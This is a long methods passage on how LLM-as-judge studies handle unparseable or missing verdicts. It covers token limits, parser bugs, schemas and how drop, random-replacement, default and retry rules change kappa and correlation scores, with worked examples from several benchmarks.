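Putting the verdict first protects it when the token limit cuts off the explanation, but not when hidden reasoning uses up all the tokens. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked models whether pieces of program code had a security flaw and required the verdict on the first line. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of its replies. This fell to 0.6% with 4,096 tokens and to zero with 32,768. The model most likely used up the lower limit on reasoning before it wrote the first visible line. DeepSeek-R1 still lacked a verdict in 11% of replies at 4,096 tokens,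 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the highest limit in 10% of its replies. Researchers therefore need to set the limit separately for each model, raising it until almost all replies are complete.

### When the parser is wrong

A parser can miss a judgment or record the wrong one. If a judge replies "four" and the parser accepts only digits, the judge has broken the format instruction but still given a judgment. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore report two rates: the share of replies that follow the requested format, and the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovers. If the second rate is much higher than the first, the judge formats its replies badly but still gives usable verdicts.

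Neither rate reveals wrong labels. In Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a judge graded a small model's trivia answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser first checked whether the reply contained the letters "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" also contains them, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The first results showed 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear, and gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 100% accuracy on its initial answers.

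Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because they had already read transcripts in which the model gave a wrong answer, so they knew the result was impossible. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first. The bug did not depend on invalid responses, so a valid response rate of 100% would not have revealed it.

Many common label sets have the same weakness. "Unsafe" contains "safe", and "not vulnerable" contains "vulnerable" even when the search matches only whole words. Similarly, a search pattern that tries the digits 1 to 9 before 10, and doesn't check where the number ends, records a score of 10 as 1. If a judge gave many tens, this bug could reverse the order of the best and worst items.

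Researchers can detect such errors by comparing recorded judgments with a sample of the original replies. The sample should include replies the parser accepted, since reading only the rejected ones can't reveal a wrong label. It also helps to count how often each label occurs, because a label that never appears can point to a bug, as can suspiciously high accuracy. If researchers save the raw replies, they can run a corrected parser on them without querying the model again.

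### Unreadable answers from the system being judged

When a model judge grades another model's response, "no answer" is a correct judgment if the response never gives a final answer. If the judge's own reply is unreadable, however, the researcher learns nothing about the response, and marking the response wrong would count the judge's failure against the answering model.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows how far apart the two rates can be. In an audit of cybersecurity tests, a judge graded 486,620 answers and returned JSON in the requested format at least 99.99% of the time. Some of the answers it graded were much less clear. In one case, a model mentioned the right type of software weakness in its reasoning, then contradicted itself and never chose one. The judge recorded "NONE", as its instructions required, and gave no credit for the mention.

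Simple text matching can credit a model with an answer it has rejected. Aamir and Bin Adil's main experiment challenged small models after they had answered correctly, to see whether they would give up the right answer. If a model gave up "Mars" by replying "it's not Mars, it's Venus", a search for "Mars" would still count the reply as correct. Text matching therefore gave a lower rate of giving in than the judge's labels did, by about 18 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 for Llama-3.2-1B.

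Even after a parser has found an answer, comparing it with the reference can introduce errors. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated parsing errors from comparison errors for 36 models. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared rule-based scores with labels from a stronger model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, the rules put Llama 3 70B's accuracy 30.4 points too low, and 29 of those points came from answers in the wrong format. On questions about a text passage, Gemma 3 4B lost 30.8 points, almost entirely because the rules extracted correct answers but failed to match them to the reference. A better format instruction could therefore reduce Llama's errors but would do little about Gemma's.

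Errors of this kind may also make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and attributed much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching and to scoring by answer probabilities. In its most striking example, Gemma 2's accuracy on science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judge graded Gemma 2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge-graded results, which must be a mistake, because twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can span at most about 0.025.

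In that example, however, the first method didn't match written answers at all, because on the multiple-choice tests it picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Two other tests did use matching. On questions about stories, where the rules counted shared words, the average rank correlation between the models' results under different templates was 0.59, compared with 0.87 under the model judge. On mathematics, where the parser recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same correlation, 0.959 and 0.965. The paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that crude matching can exaggerate sensitivity to wording and a well-built parser can avoid this.

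Some sensitivity to the template also remained when people graded the answers. On 50 difficult science questions, Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all twelve templates only 52% of the time.

These results concern the tested models' answers, so they don't directly show whether a judge's verdicts depend on wording. *JudgeSense* makes this point too, but it also argues that its strict parsing protects its results from the criticism. Strict parsing seems to do the opposite, since it is part of what *Flaw or Artifact?* criticizes. A better defense is that judges in *JudgeSense* choose from a few fixed labels, so they have few ways to express the right choice in unexpected words.

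### Ways to obtain more usable judgments

Stricter format instructions are the easiest remedy, and the cybersecurity audit suggests they may be enough for a strong judge. But Xu and colleagues used three separate sentences in their prompt to ask for a single integer and nothing else, and all seven judges still gave some invalid responses. Atreja and colleagues' experiments showed that other changes to the prompt can also alter how often models comply.

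A schema goes further by specifying the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may have. Some providers can enforce the schema during generation, so the model can produce only text that fits it. Ayyagari used this method in the main study, with each reply giving an explanation first and then a verdict of A, B or "tie". At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. Enforcing valid JSON doesn't explain all of this improvement, since a model could still repeat itself inside the explanation until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari suggests that the forced format also made such repetition less likely.

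It is less clear whether a forced format changes the judgments themselves. Ayyagari cites work from 2024 in which format restrictions affected models' performance on reasoning tasks, but points out that verdicts varied from run to run in both the free-text pilots and the main study. The schema therefore probably didn't cause the instability, though a judge might still choose different answers in the two formats.

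Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges had to write a rationale, asking about each of the five criteria in a separate reply lowered every judge's agreement with people, measured by macro-F1. Without rationales, separate replies had little effect on average. This is only indirect evidence that the form of a reply can affect the judgment, because the experiment changed how much a judge had to assess at once and did not force a schema.

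A direct test would give the same judge the same items in both formats, several times each. Repetition is necessary because verdicts also change when the format stays fixed. In Ayyagari's main study, two identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons on one benchmark. If verdicts from free text and a schema also differed on about 5%, the format would have little or no effect beyond this variation.

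A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers and take the most likely one, instead of reading a written answer. This method always yields a valid label, but it needs access to the probabilities and usually leaves no room for reasoning. The wide variation in Gemma 2's scores suggests the method may be unreliable. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested the method on six open models with pairs of code samples, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. In all six models, the probability of "yes" identified the flawed version no better than chance. Three of the same models did slightly better than chance with written verdicts, at 55% to 57%. The question was also worded differently in the two tests, which may explain part of the difference.

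A second model can also read the reply and extract the verdict, which helps with unusual wording but adds cost and a new source of error. Cichoń and Dmitruk had three models do this for the replies of 68 others. They measured the share of code pairs in which a model flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. Replacing the ordinary parser with a second model changed this score by a median of only 0.001, but individual changes ranged from −0.11 to +0.17.

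The largest changes show that extraction can amount to a new judgment. One modified gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs, so it scored 0.006. The three extractors kept its written verdict only about two thirds of the time, which raised its score to between 0.16 and 0.18. One extractor lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.111 to 0.064, and almost all the verdicts it changed went from "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable".

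Each extractor also received about 5,200 replies without a verdict line and assigned a label to all but 0.2% to 0.3% of them, dividing them fairly evenly between the two labels. Some of these replies probably implied a verdict, but it is unlikely that nearly all did. An extractor needs an explicit "no verdict" option and an instruction not to infer a verdict, as in the cybersecurity audit. Researchers should also check its output against replies they have read themselves. A fixed parser is easier to check and, for most models in this study, gave nearly the same score.

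### Valid answers that commit to nothing

A judge can give a permitted answer every time and still avoid deciding. The DICES safety data in JUDGE-BENCH allowed "Safe", "Unsafe" and "Unsure". GPT-4o's valid response rate rounded to 100% on all three parts of the dataset, but its kappas were −0.24, −0.20 and −0.22. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' preference for "Unsure" and "Unsafe" over "Safe". The human upper bound was also low, at 0.27 to 0.32 where they could estimate it.

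Both facts could explain a low kappa but not a negative one. Suppose people call 60 of 100 conversations safe and 40 unsafe, while a judge calls 50 unsafe and is unsure about the other 50. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the judge's "Unsafe" labels have no relation to the human ones, about 20 will match and kappa will be about 0. If only 5 match, kappa is (0.05 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = −0.19. To get a score like GPT-4o's, the judge must call conversations unsafe mainly when people call them safe. For example, it might react to a user's offensive question, even though people were rating the chatbot's reply, which was harmless. Reading the conversations where the judge and people disagree could test this.

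The same problem arises with ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, a rule that always answers "tie" would agree with people on 47.7% of judgments, slightly more than GPT-4o mini at 46.6%. But GPT-4o mini has a higher macro-F1, at 34.8 compared with 21.3 for the rule. Researchers can reveal such behavior by reporting how often people and the judge used each label. They shouldn't reclassify "Unsure" as invalid after seeing a poor score, because the annotators had the same option.

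A forced schema can hide indecision more completely. Suppose a judge has a 90% probability of starting its reply with "I can't", 6% with "Unsafe" and 4% with "Safe". If the schema permits only the two labels, "Unsafe" becomes the most likely reply, and the data show no sign of the refusal. An explanation field before the verdict may reveal the refusal, but only if someone reads the field or searches it for refusals.

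Adding "cannot judge" to the schema gives the model a way to decline. If the annotators had no such option, the program can record this answer as an invalid response rather than as another label. But a cautious model may use it for difficult items that people had to decide, much as the models used "Unsure" on DICES. Testing a small set of items with and without the option would show how many labels it replaces.

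## Rules for counting invalid responses and their effect on the score

When a parser finds no permitted judgment in a reply, the researcher has to decide how to count that item. Suppose a judge is asked to label 100 online comments as toxic or harmless, and people have labeled half of them toxic and half harmless. The judge gives 70 valid responses, 80% of which match the human label, and 30 invalid ones. Its agreement with people is 80% if the researcher excludes the 30 comments, about 71% if the researcher replaces the invalid responses with random labels, and 56% if the researcher counts every invalid response as a disagreement.

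All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

| Rule for invalid responses | What the resulting score measures |
|---|---|
| Drop the item | Agreement on the items the judge managed to label |
| Replace at random | Agreement of a procedure that guesses whenever the judge fails |
| Count as wrong | How often a single request produces the human label |
| Assign a default label | Agreement of a procedure that gives every failure the same label |
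| Ask again | Agreement after as many requests as it takes to get an answer |

### Who uses which rule

Atreja and colleagues dropped invalid responses and computed accuracy only on compliant replies. Yorke (2026) mostly did the same in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. In each of the main experiment's 17 runs, GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts in both orders. Only 4 of the 17,000 replies had no readable verdict.

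Dropping invalid replies can still remove many items when each item needs many replies. Yorke's comparison across all runs included a prompt only if all 34 of its verdicts were valid, so the four failures (0.02% of replies) removed four prompts (0.8%). If a share f of replies fails at random and an item needs k valid replies, the expected share of items kept is (1 − f)^k. With 34 replies per item, a 2% failure rate would remove about half the items.

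Yorke made two exceptions, both in an earlier experiment with other judges. Yorke resent fourteen prompts to Claude several days after it returned unreadable verdicts, and the program that ran Gemini retried failed items whenever it resumed after an interruption. GPT-4.1 got no such retries. With so few failures, the effect was probably small, but a larger study that mixed rules in this way would favor some judges over others.

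Bavaresco and colleagues chose random replacement for JUDGE-BENCH so that every model would have the same number of judgments on a given dataset. Their 11 models had average valid response rates from 70% for Starling-7B, a small open model, to almost 100%. Dropping each model's invalid responses would have meant scoring the models on different items. Keeping only the items that all 11 models answered validly would have avoided this, but it would have removed nearly half the collection, assuming that the models failed independently.

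ChatGPT sometimes replied that an AI cannot experience enjoyment instead of rating how likable a story was. Chiang and Lee regenerated each such reply until it contained a rating.

### Defaults in evaluation software

Researchers who use ready-made software may adopt a rule without noticing. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records an unreadable verdict as a missing value, leaves it out of the average and doesn't ask the judge again (UK AISI, *Scoring Policy*). If four items produce a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a program error and an unreadable verdict, the accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two count. However, if the tested model's answer is in the wrong format, Inspect's answer-matching scorers count it as incorrect.

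Inspect reports how many items received a score and how many did not, but these counts can hide failures. If it runs an item twice and one verdict is "correct" but the other is unreadable, the item's default average is 1.0 and Inspect counts it as scored. Only the records of the individual runs show that one verdict was unreadable.

For a panel of several judges, UK AISI's *Model Grading* accepts a grade only if more than half of the full panel gives it. If one of three judges fails, the other two must agree, or the item gets no score.

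Other tools record a zero for an unreadable grade. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that the company is phasing out, gives 0 as the default when a judge's output is not a number. The service changes a number outside the permitted range to the nearest allowed value, so a 7 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a 5. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator also records 0 for an unreadable grade but adds the label "PARSE_ERROR", so users can find the affected items and count them differently. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError* describes a toolkit for training models in which an answer with an unreadable verdict fails and receives a reward of 0.

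If a tested model's answers deserve an average of 0.80 and the judge fails on 5% of them, counting the failures as zeros lowers the reported average to 0.76. There is a decent argument for this rule in training. If failures were excluded instead, the model could learn to raise its reward by writing answers that confuse the judge whenever a poor grade was likely. The argument doesn't apply when comparing a judge with human annotators, because nobody is training the texts' authors on the result.

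Phoenix, an evaluation tool from Arize, shows "NOT_PARSABLE" in place of a label when it can't parse the judge's output. Arize advises raising the token limit and, if that doesn't help, checking whether the output matches the permitted choices. The marker keeps the failures visible, but the user still has to decide how to count them.

Counting invalid responses as wrong is most defensible when the tested model was told how to present its answer. Even then, the score mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to follow the format. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a test in which models measure features of medical images. On the tumor task, a strict search pattern rejected 23.0% of all 43,938 answers and 85% of the answers from one Llama model. The project counts these as misses in its main report and publishes a second version in which another model looks for the answer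 wherever it appears. The difference between the two versions shows how much of each model's apparent failure was due to format. A study of model judges could publish two scores in the same way.

### How random replacement changes kappa

The effect of random replacement is easy to calculate if the judge is equally likely to fail on every comment. Let Po be the observed agreement on valid responses and Pe the chance agreement on those responses. Let f be the share of responses that are invalid, and q the probability that a random label matches the human one.

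Valid responses make up 1 − f of the completed data and replacements make up f, so the observed agreement becomes

(1 − f)Po + fq

Chance agreement changes in the same way:

(1 − f)Pe + fq

The term fq appears in both because a random label agrees with people only by chance. When kappa subtracts one from the other, fq cancels in the numerator but remains in the denominator:

new κ = (1 − f)(Po − Pe) / (1 − (1 − f)Pe − fq)

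If q equals Pe, the denominator is 1 − Pe, and the new kappa is (1 − f) times the original. With 30% invalid responses, kappa falls by 30%. q and Pe are equal when the random labels have the same proportions as the judge's valid labels. They are also equal when people use every label equally often, however often the judge uses each one.

The 100 comments at the start of this section meet the second condition. The table shows how kappa changes under four ways of counting the 30 invalid responses.

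| Treatment of the invalid responses | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Replace them at random | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Treat "invalid" as a third label | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Give each the label people did not choose | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Counting a failure as wrong can mean giving it a third label or giving it the opposite of the human label. Observed agreement is 56% either way, but kappa is 0.32 with the third label and 0.12 with the opposite label. People never use the third label, so it can't match theirs even by chance, and chance agreement falls to 0.35. This is the formula above with q set to 0. Using the opposite label keeps chance agreement at 0.50, but it treats the judge as if it had actively chosen the wrong answer 30 times, which is hard to justify when it chose nothing. A paper that reports kappa with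 failures "counted as wrong" needs to specify which version it used.

Krippendorff's alpha, which allows missing values, doesn't avoid the choice either. If each comment has one human label and one label from the judge, a missing label leaves nothing to compare, and the comment drops out of the calculation.

### What JUDGE-BENCH drew from

Kappa falls below 1 − f times its value on the valid responses when random labels match people's labels less often than the judge's labels would by chance. Suppose people and a judge both call 90% of comments harmless, and their labels match on 91% of the valid responses. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.50. If 30% of all responses are invalid and are replaced with random labels drawn in the same 90:10 proportions, the replacements match people's labels with probability 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.35. If the two labels are equally likely to be drawn,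 that probability is 0.50, and kappa falls to 0.23.

Bavaresco and colleagues write that replacements for invalid responses were "randomly sampled from the relevant set of categorical or graded annotations", but they don't make clear what this set contains. It could be the list of permitted answers, each equally likely, or the human judgments for that dataset, in which case common labels would be drawn more often. Their software documentation names the script that computes the scores, eval_responses.py, but doesn't describe how replacements are drawn. A researcher who wants to reproduce or correct the published scores would need to check the script.

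Replacing invalid responses with random labels moves every kappa toward zero, including negative ones, so a judge that agrees with people less than chance would predict can improve its score by failing to answer. On the crowdsourced part of DICES, Bavaresco and colleagues found a kappa of −0.22 for GPT-4o, based on its own labels. OLMo-7B, a small open model, scored −0.03 in the same test, mainly because it gave a valid response only 16% of the time and the rest of its labels were random.

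The paper also attributes the low scores on medical safety partly to random answers, since many models refused to give a label. This can't be the main reason, because Mistral 7B gave a valid response every time on that dataset and had a kappa of −0.03, and Llama 3.1 70B had the same kappa with 96% valid responses. GPT-4o answered only 35% of the time on average, and its kappa was 0.01.

### How it changes a correlation

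For ratings, a random replacement has no relation to the human rating of the same item. It therefore adds nothing to the covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, and the covariance drops to 1 − f of its former value. A correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both sets of scores, so the new value is

new r = (1 − f) × r × s / s′

where s is the standard deviation of the judge's valid ratings and s′ that of the completed ratings, including the replacements. The human ratings haven't changed. If d is the standard deviation of the random draws and m the difference between their mean and the mean of the valid ratings, then

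s′² = (1 − f)s² + fd² + f(1 − f)m²

If the draws have the same mean and variance as the valid ratings, s′ equals s and the correlation is multiplied by 1 − f, as kappa is when q = Pe. If the draws vary more widely or have a different mean, s′ is larger and the correlation shrinks further.

Model judges often use only part of a scale. Suppose a judge gives half of the stories a 3 and half a 4, and the researcher replaces 30% of its ratings with numbers drawn at random from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The valid ratings have a variance of 0.25 and the draws a variance of 2. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.19, compared with 0.35 if the draws had the same distribution as the judge's valid ratings.

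JUDGE-BENCH used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. Ranking limits the influence of unusually high or low draws, so in this example a Spearman correlation of 0.50 falls only to 0.27. If the draws follow the same distribution as the valid ratings, the correlation is multiplied by exactly 1 − f on average.

The same formula covers software defaults that record a zero, because a constant default is a "draw" with no variance and a mean that may be far from the judge's usual scores. If a judge's valid scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 5% of its replies become zeros, the Pearson correlation with human scores falls from 0.50 to 0.24, even though the valid scores haven't changed. The Spearman correlation falls only to about 0.45, because the zeros take the lowest ranks no matter how far they are below the other scores.

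### When a default label flatters the judge

A default label can also raise a score. Suppose a judge marks comments as toxic or not, people answer "no" for 90% of them, and the judge matches people on 80% of its valid responses. If 30% of the responses are invalid and the program records each as "no", accuracy becomes

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.83

Counting invalid responses as "no" raises the judge's score by three points, because "no" is correct more often than the judge is. If the judge gave an invalid response to every comment, it would score 90%.

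A default label inflates kappa less easily than accuracy. Suppose the judge correctly labels 80% of the toxic comments and 80% of the harmless ones. Of its valid responses, 26% are "yes", which gives a chance agreement of 0.692 and a kappa of 0.35. With the default label, chance agreement rises to 0.754 and kappa falls to 0.31, although accuracy rises by three points. The share of toxic comments caught falls from 80% to 56%, which would matter far more to a researcher looking for toxic comments than the gain in accuracy.

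A program can assign a default label to invalid responses by accident. For example, code that records "yes" if the reply contains "yes" and "no" otherwise will record refusals and truncated replies as "no". The valid response rate would then be 100%, and the data would contain no sign of the failures.

Default labels make sense when they match what will happen in practice. If a website plans to send every comment with an unreadable verdict to a moderator, counting those comments as toxic gives a realistic estimate of the moderators' workload. But it provides little evidence about whether the model and the annotators read the instructions the same way.

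### Working backwards from a published score

If a paper reports both kappa and the valid response rate, a reader can sometimes undo the effect of random replacement by dividing kappa by that rate. On LLMBar-natural, where a judge must choose which of two outputs follows an instruction, Starling-7B gave a valid response only 33% of the time and had a published kappa of 0.28. GPT-4o scored 0.84 with no invalid responses. Dividing 0.28 by 0.33 gives Starling-7B a kappa of about 0.85. If the two answers were about equally common among the human labels and Starling-7B's failures were unrelated to the items, its valid responses agreed with the human labels about as well as GPT-4o's did.

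This calculation illustrates the formula and is not a reliable estimate of Starling's ability. If about 100 of the 419 items in the two LLMBar datasets are in the natural set, Starling gave about 33 valid responses there, and a kappa of 0.85 would mean that 30 or 31 of them were right. The other 67 labels were random. Chance in those labels alone would give the published kappa a standard deviation of about 0.08. Dividing by 0.33 gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the estimate, so it could easily have been 0.60 instead of 0.85.

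Starling may also have answered mainly when the choice was easy, in which case its agreement on the other items would have been lower. There is some evidence for this in its kappa of 0.46 on the same dataset with the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and allowed 1,000 tokens. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because Bavaresco and colleagues don't give a valid response rate for that prompt and reasoning can change a model's choices. But if the longer limit let Starling answer most of the items, 0.46 is probably closer to its agreement on the whole dataset than 0.85 is.

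The calculation is useless when very few responses are valid. One JUDGE-BENCH dataset has 300 model-written solutions to logic problems, and the judge must say whether the reasoning in each is sound. Starling's valid response rate there was 5%, or about 15 replies, and its kappa was 0.01. Dividing the kappa by the rate gives 0.20, but chance variation in the 285 random labels would give this estimate a standard deviation of more than 1.

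### The noise in a single draw

The formulas give the average score over many random replacements. A study that draws the random labels only once gets a score that also depends on luck. In the example with 100 comments and 30 invalid responses, an average of 15 random labels match, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Kappa therefore averages 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.055, and about one draw in twenty puts it below 0.31 or above 0.53. With 1,000 comments and the same failure rate, kappa's standard deviation is 0.017.

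The researcher can easily remove this noise by repeating the replacement a thousand times and reporting the average, or by putting the known proportions into the formula instead of drawing replacements. Bavaresco and colleagues don't mention repeating their draws. This hardly matters for most of their models, because nearly all responses were valid. But Starling gave usable ratings for only 11% of the 52 recipes, or about six per property, so its correlation of 0.04 on the recipes is almost no evidence about its judgments.

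Averaging over draws doesn't recover the missing information. After replacement the spreadsheet has 100 labels, but only 70 are judgments. The usual standard error of kappa, which covers random variation in both the items and the draws, is about 0.10 if the researcher drops the 30 comments and 0.09 after random replacement. The second figure is slightly lower only because kappa is lower. Relative to kappa, the error is 16% with dropping and 22% with replacement.

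### Asking again

Asking the model again after an invalid response can produce a real judgment. Many human annotators work under a similar constraint, since an online form may not let them continue without choosing an answer. If each request has a 30% chance of failing, regardless of the item and earlier attempts, three requests per item would leave 2.7% of items without a judgment on average.

Retrying often doesn't fix an invalid response. The models in JUDGE-BENCH always chose the most likely next token, so sending the same prompt again would usually have produced the same invalid response. A model that refuses an item because of its content may also refuse it every time. The researcher then has to change the prompt or allow random variation in the model's replies, so the judgments on those items come from a slightly different judge. Researchers also need a limit on the number of attempts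 and a rule for items that still have no judgment after the last one.

Asking a model again until it gives a rating also discards its refusals, which can bias the score. Suppose that for a violent story, a judge refuses half the time, rates likability 3 in 40% of its replies and 1 in the other 10%. If the researcher repeats the question until a rating appears, the rating will be 3 four times out of five, and the average will be 2.6. If the refusals were partly a reaction to the violence, this average overstates how likable the model found the story. Something similar may have happened in Chiang and Lee's study, where they noticed that ChatGPT gave low likability ratings to violent or impolite stories and sometimes refused to rate likability. However, they attribute the refusals to ChatGPT being an AI, not to the content, and they don't report how many refusals there were or which stories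 they concerned.

The selection becomes much worse if a researcher asks again about valid judgments that look wrong, since verdicts vary between identical requests. When Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times with the same prompt and the most repeatable setting, the outcome for a pair of answers (a win for either model or a tie) differed between two runs for 21.2% of prompts on average. The two models were closely matched, so this rate is probably higher than on other tasks. Suppose a second request would change a fifth of a judge's yes/no labels, and the judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 items. Asking again only about the 20 disagreements would turn about four into agreements and raise the score to 84% without improving the judge. The parser alone should decide which replies need another request, and the researcher shouldn't look at the human labels until all the replies are in.

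If a request to the judge fails with a technical error, Inspect's optional retry setting can rerun the whole item, so that the tested model produces a new answer and the judge grades that instead. This does no harm when the aim is to measure the tested model, but human ratings of the old answer would not apply to the new one.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule can change which of two judges scores higher. Suppose a second judge labels all 100 comments and agrees with people on 74 of them, for a kappa of 0.48. The first judge scores higher (0.60) if the researcher drops its invalid responses, but lower (0.42) if the researcher replaces them with random labels. The first judge agrees with people more often when it gives a valid label, but the second is more useful to someone who needs a label for every comment and can ask only once.

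In a study of whether a model judges as people do, the score on valid responses is the best main result because it includes only judgments the model made. The valid response rate must be reported with it. A judge that answers only three easy items and agrees with people on all of them gets a perfect score, and only its valid response rate would show that the score is nearly meaningless. Random replacement penalizes such a judge, but it combines how often the judge answers and how well it agrees with people into one number. A kappa of 0.42 could come from a judge with moderate agreement that always answers, or from a better one that gives invalid responses 30% of the time.

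A researcher can compare several judges fairly by scoring them only on the items they all answered, as long as enough items remain. If one judge's invalid responses would remove most of the items, it is better to report that judge separately than to shrink the dataset for every judge or fill the gaps with random labels. For a judge that will run unsupervised, the most informative score comes from handling invalid responses as the finished system will, whether by asking again, assigning a default label or having a person check the item.

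Counting every failure as a disagreement gives a useful lower limit on agreement. In the example, the judge matched people on 56 of 100 comments, so its agreement would have been 56% if every missing label had been wrong and 86% if every one had been right. This range holds regardless of why the judge failed, but the formulas for random replacement don't hold if failures are concentrated in certain items.

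Researchers should choose a rule for counting invalid responses before seeing the scores. They should also mark every invalid response in the published data, as NeMo Evaluator does, so that others can recompute the result under a different rule.

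## Invalid responses that cluster in certain items, models or conditions

The formulas for random replacement assume that a judge is equally likely to fail on every item. In practice, model judges refuse certain topics, run out of tokens on difficult texts and hedge on borderline cases, so the items without a judgment often differ from the rest. Whether a researcher can safely drop those items depends on why the judgments are missing.

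### Three kinds of missing judgment

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 posts as harmful or harmless, and 400 of them are about violence. If it always gave a valid response, it would call 260 posts harmful and agree with people on 820. But it gives invalid responses for 200 posts.

The failures may have nothing to do with the posts, for example if the connection to the model sometimes breaks. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. The remaining 800 posts are then a random sample of the 1,000, so dropping the other 200 makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.

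Alternatively, the judge may fail on a random half of the posts about violence and on no others. Statisticians call this "missing at random", meaning that the failures are random only among posts with the same observed features, in this case the topic. Dropping the failures biases the score if posts about violence are harder to judge. The researcher can correct this by computing agreement for each topic and weighting each result by the topic's share of all 1,000 posts.

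The judge may also refuse to rate the 200 posts it would have rated most harmful. The chance of refusal then depends on the missing rating, even among posts on the same topic. These data are missing not at random, and weighting by topic doesn't correct the bias.

In symbols, let Y be the judgment the judge would have given and X the features the researcher can observe for every item:

- Missing completely at random: P(valid | X, Y) = P(valid)
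- Missing at random: P(valid | X, Y) = P(valid | X)
- Missing not at random: P(valid | X, Y) depends on Y even when X is known

The table compares the three cases. With no failures, the judge would call half of the posts about violence harmful and agree with people on 70% of them. It would call 10% of the other 600 posts harmful and agree with people on 90% of them. In the last row, 160 of the refused posts are about violence, and the judge would have agreed with people on 95% of the refused posts in each group.

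| Cause of the 200 failures | Called harmful | Agreement | Called harmful, weighted | Agreement, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 26% | 82% | 26% | 82% |
| Unrelated to the posts | 26% | 82% | 26% | 82% |
| Half of the violent posts | 20% | 85% | 26% | 82% |
| The most harmful posts | 7.5% | 79% | 8.8% | 75% |

In the last row, weighting moves the agreement score further from the correct 82%, because the violent posts that remain are mostly borderline and weighting makes them count for more. Dropping the refusals lowers this judge's score because the posts it refuses are extremely harmful, and such posts are easy to label. If a judge gave invalid responses on borderline posts instead, dropping them would make its score too high.

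A failure rate that clearly differs between topics rules out the first kind of missing data. But the valid responses alone can't show whether failures also depend on the missing judgments. Human labels help because the researcher can check whether failures are more common among posts that people called harmful. They don't fully solve the problem, because among those posts the judge in this example still answers mainly the ones it considers harmless or borderline. There may also be no judgment behind a refusal, in which case Y can only mean the label the model would give if forced to choose.

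### Where JUDGE-BENCH's judges failed

In Bavaresco and colleagues' results, most models' invalid responses come mainly from a few datasets. The table shows each model's overall valid response rate, its rate and kappa on Medical-safety, and its lowest rate on any other dataset.

| Model | Overall | Medical-safety | Kappa on Medical-safety | Lowest rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | −0.03 | 100% |
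| Mixtral 8x22B | 100% | 97% | −0.02 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 96% | −0.03 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 89% | 0.01 | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99% | 97% | −0.03 | 90% |
| Command R+ | 99% | 78% | 0.01 | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 85% | 0.00 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 35% | 0.01 | 87% |
| Command R | 95% | 33% | 0.01 | 67% |
| OLMo-7B | 84% | 85% | −0.02 | 16% |
| Starling-7B | 70% | 22% | 0.00 | 5% |

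GPT-4o's overall rate of valid responses is 99%, and its rate rounds to 100% on every dataset except Medical-safety and the news summaries of SummEval. The models' overall rates match an average that gives equal weight to each of the 123 properties judged, so they depend heavily on a single set of grammar questions that accounts for 63 of them. If each of the 32 rows in the published results counted equally instead, OLMo-7B's rate would fall from 84% to 75%.

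Averaged over the 11 models, the valid response rate was 74% on Medical-safety, 87% on the logic problems, 88% and 89% on two parts of DICES, and 89% on the recipes. It was between 92% and 98% on all the others. Starling-7B and OLMo-7B produced nearly all the invalid responses on the logic problems. The other nine models averaged over 99% there, but only 79% on Medical-safety.

Medical-safety contains 3,701 medical questions from an online forum, each with an answer. The judge classifies how serious the question is and how risky the answer is. GPT-4o probably gave invalid responses much more often on one of these tasks than on the other. Its 35% invalid-response rate is an average over the two, with a published spread of 0.37. If that spread is the standard deviation, the rates were about 61% and 9%.

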